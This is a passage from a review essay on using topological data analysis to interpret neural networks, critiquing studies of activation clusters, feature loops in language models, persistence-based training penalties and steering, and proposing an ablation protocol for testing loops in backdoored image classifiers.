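It uses two measures to compare clusters with the true classes. Purity is the share of inputs that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Homogeneity is the share of inputs that fall in the cluster containing the largest part of their class. The main experiment used 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten classes, and a vision transformer with 96 per cent test accuracy. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11.

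This rise may be abrupt partly because of how the threshold is chosen. For each layer, *HOLE* selects the threshold that maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. If every photograph forms its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, so the score is 0.715. Larger clusters are selected only if they score higher than this, so a small improvement between two layers could cause a large jump in homogeneity. The high value in layer 11 is still good evidence that the classes are well separated there.

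The experiments with damaged networks and images bear more directly on behaviour. Random specks on 10 per cent of the pixels lowered accuracy from 96 to 62 per cent, and the clusters merged much earlier. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced accuracy by only 2 points, but homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. In a second network, ResNet-50, the same compression left accuracy at 89.5 per cent and still changed the clusters. The paper interprets this as damage that accuracy does not reveal. It could equally mean that the network did not need the lost structure for its answers, much as the ignored units changed the ring's diagram without affecting the output.

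*HOLE* identifies which inputs a layer groups together, but not which neurons group them or whether later layers use the grouping. The classifier with shifted output units would receive the same scores as the unshifted one in every hidden layer, even though it is wrong at least 95 per cent of the time.

### Learned features in place of neurons

Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to dates and another to legal citations. Two informal projects applied topology to the features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

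*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a LessWrong article, uses Mapper, which produces a graph of overlapping groups rather than a persistence diagram. The article interprets each group by the words that most often activate its features. In one sequence of three neighbouring groups, the first has "attributed to" and "associated with", the second has "connect" and "belong", and the third has "in conjunction with" and "according to". The article interprets this sequence as a progression towards more explicit relationships.

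This reading is reasonable, but the words allow others. While preparing code to accompany the article, a commenter found a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had misleading automatic descriptions. The commenter suggests that a single component of the model might produce or use them all, but had not checked. The code compares features by their directions in the layer instead of by how often they occur together, which gives somewhat different graphs. The method locates learned features, but nobody tested whether a group has a common effect on the model's output.

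PersLens, described in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, uses persistence diagrams. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some features of GPT-2 small arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and PersLens is meant to automate the search for such cases. It groups features with similar directions and collects tokens that activate them. It then rebuilds the layer's activations from those features alone, keeps the 20 main directions of variation, and computes H1. Finally, it gives each group two ring scores, which are high when one loop stands out from the rest.

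The p-values of 0.005 reported for several groups are weak evidence. All the published p-values are multiples of 1/201, which suggests a comparison with 200 random clouds, so 0.005 is the lowest possible value. About five of the 1,000 groups in one version of the search would reach it by chance on each score. The two scores can also disagree. In the other version, three groups had a p-value of 0.005 on the score that compares a loop's death with its birth, but their score for size relative to the whole cloud rounded to zero.

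PersLens did not find the circles of days and months, which were a natural check on its method. One of its highest-scoring groups responded mainly to the beginnings of documents, many of which started with the letter E. The author calls the results underwhelming and suspects that the sample of a million tokens was too small or that the ready-made autoencoder was unsuitable. Either explanation is possible, since Gardinazzi and colleagues found a loop of months in a larger model by choosing the prompts themselves. The project did not test whether any of its loops affect the model's predictions.

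PersLens finds loops first and then looks for their meaning. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) instead starts with candidate meanings, such as the direction an animal's head is facing, and checks which of them goes round the same hole as each loop in the data. The method doesn't require choosing one cycle through the points, and it flags loops that no candidate accounts for. It has worked on artificial data, simulated molecules and recordings from animal brains, but it needs a strong loop. On an artificial network, a match would identify what a loop of inputs represents, but not whether later layers use it.

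## Testing the claim by intervention

If the shape of a network's activations helps explain its accuracy, then changing the shape should change the accuracy. Kostić's schema requires this counterfactual, and tracing a loop to particular neurons does not establish it. Rabiza notes that evidence from interventions is rare in topological data analysis. The experiments that come closest to providing it penalise a persistence summary during training, fix a layer's weights in a chosen shape, or edit the activations of a language model.

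### What a fair test needs

To test the claim that a higher average death reduces the generalisation gap, the experimenter has to raise the average death, then recompute it on fresh inputs to confirm that it rose. The mean correlation, the size of the weights and the training accuracy should stay as close to their old values as possible. A drop in training accuracy, for example, could shrink the gap by itself. The experimenter also needs a control, which is a change of similar size that doesn't alter the average death, because any effect might come from the disturbance itself.

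The main obstacle is that a persistence diagram depends only on distances, so an intervention cannot change the diagram without changing some of the distances. If accuracy then falls, the cause might be the change in distances rather than the change in topology. However, some changes to the distances leave the diagram unchanged, and these can serve as controls.

In the ring of four neurons, neighbours correlate at 0.6 and opposite pairs at 0.3. In an ideal experiment, the experimenter would exchange some of these values.

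| Change | Correlations altered | Mean correlation | Average H0 death | Loop in H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: exchange DA with AC | 2 | 0.5, as before | 0.4, as before | disappears |
| Control: exchange AB with AC, and CD with BD | 4 | 0.5, as before | 0.4, as before | (0.4, 0.7), as before |

After the control, the neurons still form a ring, but in the order A, C, B, D. The control alters twice as many correlations as the treatment, so if accuracy fell only after the treatment, the experimenter would have good evidence that the loop mattered. A single result could still be due to something special about A and C, so the experimenter would need to repeat the experiment on many rings.

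In a real network, the experimenter can exchange correlations only by changing weights or activations, which also changes what the neurons compute. The result can depend on the method. For example, adding the earlier neuron that summed the ring's outputs would fill the loop, but without outgoing connections the neuron could not affect accuracy. Anyone making a claim about the loop therefore has to specify the kind of change, such as further training or removing the loop's neurons.

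### A penalty that raises the average death

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, came close to intervening on the average death itself. They trained networks to minimise the usual classification loss plus a penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The penalty had two versions, where d stands for the H0 deaths:

- **Sum penalty:** −(sum of d)
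- **Spread penalty:** −½ (average of d) + ½ (standard deviation of d)

Minimising the sum penalty raises the deaths. Minimising the spread penalty raises their average and makes them more even. The 2022 study of competition networks had linked this pattern to smaller gaps among networks of the same depth. Each death is the length of an edge in the minimum spanning tree, so both penalties weaken the correlations on the tree and leave out the rest.

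They trained eleven networks. Three were fully connected networks for recognising handwritten digits, and eight were networks similar to VGG16 from the competition's CIFAR-10 task. They also trained each network with no penalty, with two standard penalties on the size of the weights, and with a penalty on the average absolute correlation between all pairs of neurons. This last penalty is the most informative control because it lowers correlations without singling out the tree.

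The averages and ranks in this table follow from the published test accuracies, and rank 1 is best.

| Penalty | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 networks | Average rank, all eleven networks | p-value against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 4.7 | – |
| Sum | 69.2% | 2.2 | 0.018 |
| Spread | 69.5% | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| All correlations | 68.2% | 4.0 | 0.900 |
| Squared weights | 68.2% | 3.8 | 0.785 |
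| Absolute weights | 68.0% | 4.5 | 0.900 |

Both tree penalties beat training without a penalty. Only the spread penalty clearly beat the all-correlations penalty (p = 0.036, against 0.159 for the sum penalty). The sum and spread penalties did not differ detectably from each other (p = 0.900), and each gave higher accuracy than the all-correlations penalty on nine of the eleven networks, so these results do not show that only the spread penalty works. Neither clearly beat the ordinary penalty on squared weights (p = 0.380 for sum and 0.122 for spread).

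The comparison between penalised and unpenalised networks favours the penalties. Ballester and colleagues tried nine weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, but they seem to have trained each unpenalised network only once. Even without a penalty, the best of nine runs would usually beat a single run. On one of the digit networks, accuracy was 63.6 per cent without a penalty and between 87.0 and 88.3 per cent with any of the five penalties, including the two that ignore correlations, so the unpenalised run had probably gone badly. Comparisons between penalties are fairer because each was tried with nine weights. However, the eleven networks are not independent cases, because ten of them are five designs, each trained with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

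The study suggests that it matters which correlations between neurons training weakens. Penalising only those on the tree added 1.3 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.3 for penalising all of them. Ballester and colleagues had expected this because research on brains suggests that some redundancy between neurons is useful.

The study provides much less evidence about topology. It provides none about loops, because the penalties use only H0. Even for H0, a simpler rule might work as well, such as penalising each neuron's strongest correlation or the strongest correlations anywhere in the network. These rules differ from the tree penalties. For example, a group of 100 near-identical neurons has 4,950 strong correlations, but only 99 of them are on the tree. If a simpler rule worked equally well, it would not have mattered that the tree connects all the neurons.

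The paper also does not report whether the average death rose or how the mean correlation changed. A rise is not guaranteed, because in the CIFAR-10 networks the penalties covered only the output layer and the 0.5 per cent of neurons in each hidden layer with the largest average activation on the current batch of 256 images. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by changing which neurons had the largest activations, without making the whole network less correlated. With 256 images, unrelated neurons correlate at about 0.06 by chance, so part of the penalty acts on noise.

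Finally, the reported outcome is test accuracy, not the generalisation gap. The results support using the spread penalty to train networks like these, but not the claim that a higher average death shrinks the gap.

### Filters fixed in a circle

Rabiza considers a study of image filters one of the clearest cases of evidence from manipulation. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) examined weights instead of activations. Each point was a convolutional filter, described by its nine weights. They pooled 6,400 first-layer filters from 100 networks trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and kept the 30 per cent in the densest regions. These filters formed one long-lived loop. Each filter detects an edge between light and dark, and the direction of the edge turns steadily around the loop.

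To test whether this circle was useful, they built it into new networks. They fixed the first layer to filters spaced around an ideal circle, trained the other layers on MNIST, and tested the networks on the house numbers in SVHN. For comparison, they fixed the first layer to random filters in some networks and trained all the layers in others.

| First layer | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on SVHN |
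|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ideal circle | about 99% | 28% |
| Fixed, random | about 99% | 12% |
| Trained normally | about 99% | 11% |

All three kinds of network did equally well on MNIST, so the difference on SVHN does not come from better performance on the original task. The random filters were also fixed, so the gain does not come simply from fixing the first layer. But the SVHN figures are averages of only three runs, and 28 per cent accuracy is still poor when random guessing gives 10 per cent.

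Rabiza concludes that the experiment shows sufficiency, since adding the circle improves performance, but not necessity, because nobody removed a circle that a network had already learned. The experiment also doesn't show that the circle is why these filters improved accuracy. They were compared with random filters, which are usually poor edge detectors, so the improvement could have come from better edge detection.

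A half circle of filters would be a better control. Turning an edge filter by 180 degrees swaps its light and dark sides. Half the circle would therefore still contain edges at every angle, each with only one order of light and dark, but would not form a loop. If these filters transferred to SVHN as well as the full circle did, the loop would be unnecessary.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that the loop is not the main reason. The pooled filters of many networks trained normally on MNIST also form a circle, yet these networks scored only 11 per cent on SVHN. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant circle of edge filters in the first layer of networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, yet the version with two convolutional layers reached about 77 per cent accuracy on that task. Its second layer did contain a circle, so this result is evidence only about the first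 layer.

A further experiment gave networks extra inputs computed with fixed filters. Filters from the circle helped most, making training 2 times faster on MNIST and 3.5 times faster on SVHN. Filters from a Klein bottle, a more complicated surface that includes line detectors as well as edge detectors, helped less, and random filters helped least. What the individual filters detect explains this ranking at least as well as their topology does.

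The study is also only indirect evidence about activations. Detectors for similar edges tend to respond to the same images, so a circle of filters would probably form a ring in the functional graph too, but Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did not compute that graph.

### Steering with topologically similar examples

*TIPS* changes how language models respond to ill-posed questions, which have no valid answer or several possible ones. A person might ask when India tested a nuclear weapon at Pokhran, for example, without saying which of its tests they mean. The aim is to make the model ask for clarification or decline to answer instead of guessing. The method has four steps:

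1. Compute seven persistence summaries of the question's tokens at one layer, three from H0 and four from H1.
2. Find the training questions with the most similar summaries, taking equal numbers that the model had handled well and that it had answered without noticing the problem.
3. Average the activations of each group and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Multiply the resulting vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's internal state at every token of the prompt and of the response.

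Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the responses were acceptable. The tests used AmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible interpretations, and CLAMBER, which covers eight kinds of ill-posed question.

| Model and questions | Acceptable with *TIPS* | Acceptable with rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLAMBER | 57.0% | 41.7% |
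| Qwen3.5 9B, AmbigQA | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, CLAMBER | 36.4% | 23.5% |
| Average | 51.15% | 27.43% |

The figure of 27.43 per cent is the rate for a rival steering method, not the rate before steering. The test included only questions where an earlier judge had found the unsteered model's answer unacceptable, so the rate before steering was close to zero by design. A model that always asked for clarification would also score perfectly on these questions. A fuller test would check whether the steered model still answers clear questions.

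The rival method changes only seven neurons and uses the same direction for every question, whereas *TIPS* changes the whole activation vector and computes a new direction each time. Either difference could explain the results. To isolate the effect of topology, one would keep the rest of *TIPS* but choose the examples at random or by ordinary similarity between activations. The paper reports no such comparison.

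That comparison should include question length. One of the seven summaries is the five longest-lived components' share of the total H0 lifetime. If all the lifetimes were equal, this share would be 5/9 for a 10-token question and 5/19 for a 20-token question. Questions may therefore have similar topology partly because they have similar lengths.

The paper compares H0 with H1 only for classifying questions. On AmbigQA, the three H0 summaries alone did as well as all seven together, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 78.6 in both cases. On CLAMBER, adding the H1 (loop) summaries raised the average score from 36.5 to 39.4 and helped in all eight models. This is better evidence for loops than most studies provide, but it concerns prediction. No experiment steered the models using H0 alone, so it is unclear whether loops improved the choice of examples.

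The intervention does not change the topology it relies on. Adding the same vector to every token of the prompt moves the whole point cloud without changing any distance within it, so the prompt's persistence diagram at that layer is identical before and after steering, even though the model's behaviour changes. The method uses topology to choose the examples, but steers with an ordinary activation vector. To test whether the cloud's shape affects the response, an experiment would have to change the distances between tokens and compare the effect with that of a uniform shift of similar size.

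### Circles found and tested without persistence

Some of the best causal evidence about shapes in language models comes from work that does not use persistence diagrams. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features in sparse autoencoders and found circles of days and months. They then checked that each circle was a single two-dimensional feature. They define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

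They next looked for a task that might need the circle, and chose arithmetic that wraps around, such as counting forward from Saturday. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that both models use them for this arithmetic. Unlike starting from a diagram, this approach gives researchers a specific hypothesis about what the shape is for, so they know which behaviour should change when they intervene.

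The causal step is necessary because a model can contain a shape without using it. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues, which found that a language model arranged the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape, but that this arrangement was not causal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) observed that most causal studies until then had looked at single directions or other linear units. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied causal tests to the curved representations that a language model uses to decide where to break a line of text, again without using persistence.

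A later study showed that a circle of activations can affect a model's behaviour without being continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They moved an early layer's activation along the curve at a constant speed. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. This suggests that the circle consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous range.

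Engels and colleagues proposed that positions between two days on the circle represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. They found that 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

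The next experiment was an intervention that could serve as a model for work on persistence. The model had to predict an hour to complete prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Because the distances were equal, the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference. The experiment also included moves of matched size in random directions.

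A persistence diagram of the seven averages could not have settled this question. Seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that lasts from 0.87 to 1.95, whether or not the model uses the space between them. A cloud of points from many prompts would be more informative, because the loop would be born near 0 if the points spread all the way around the circle and just under 0.87 if they formed seven tight clusters. But only an intervention can show whether positions between the days affect the output.

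### A protocol for testing one loop

None of these studies removes a loop from a functional graph and checks whether behaviour changes. The loops that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found in image classifiers with backdoors would be a good place to start, because they lead to a specific prediction. If a loop contributes to the backdoor, removing its neurons should stop the trigger from working and leave accuracy on ordinary images much the same.

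1. **Find the loop.** Use one set of inputs to find the loop and keep another for the test. Many cycles can represent the same loop, so trace it in several ways and choose neurons that keep appearing.
2. **Remove its neurons.** Replace each neuron's activation with its average over the inputs. Setting it to zero is riskier, because later layers may never have received such values during training. Then recompute the diagram, since near-duplicates of the removed neurons may keep the loop open.
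3. **Remove matched neurons.** Choose the same number of neurons from the same layers, with similar variances, outgoing weights and correlations with other neurons, whose removal leaves the loop in place. Repeat this with many such sets.
4. **Restore the neurons.** Put the original activations back one neuron at a time, in several different orders, and measure both the loop's lifetime and the behaviour at each step.
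5. **Compare.** Check whether removing the loop had a larger effect than removing the matched sets, and whether the behaviour returned together with the loop.

Suppose, in an invented example, that removing the loop's neurons lowers the backdoor's success rate by 80 percentage points, and that removing only 1 of 200 matched sets lowers it at least as much. If the loop's neurons were no different from the matched ones, a result this extreme would have a probability of about 2/201, or 0.01. If removing the matched sets instead typically lowered the rate by 75 to 85 points, the loop's neurons would still contribute to the backdoor, but no more than similar neurons do.

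The restoration step helps to distinguish the effect of the loop from the individual effects of its neurons. A ring of four neurons has no loop until all four are restored, whatever the order. The backdoor should therefore return only with the last neuron if it depends on the loop, but gradually if each neuron contributes separately.

| Neurons restored | Loop's lifetime | Success rate if the loop matters | Success rate if neurons contribute separately |
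|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 90% | 90% |

A sudden return of the behaviour would still not prove that the loop was responsible, because the behaviour can depend on all four neurons together for reasons unrelated to their correlations. The experimenter should therefore run the same restoration test on groups of strongly correlated neurons that form no loop. A larger ring can lose a neuron or two without losing its loop, so the experimenter should test whether the behaviour follows the loop's measured lifetime as it shrinks and grows. A negative result would not rule out the loop's role either, because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing neurons.

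A loop in an input point cloud does not correspond to particular neurons that could be removed. If the loop lies mostly in one plane, as the one formed by the days of the week does, an experimenter can remove the activations' variation in that plane and compare the effect with that of removing the same amount of variation in other planes. The experimenter can then test whether the model uses position along the loop by moving activations around it, with equally large moves in other directions as controls.
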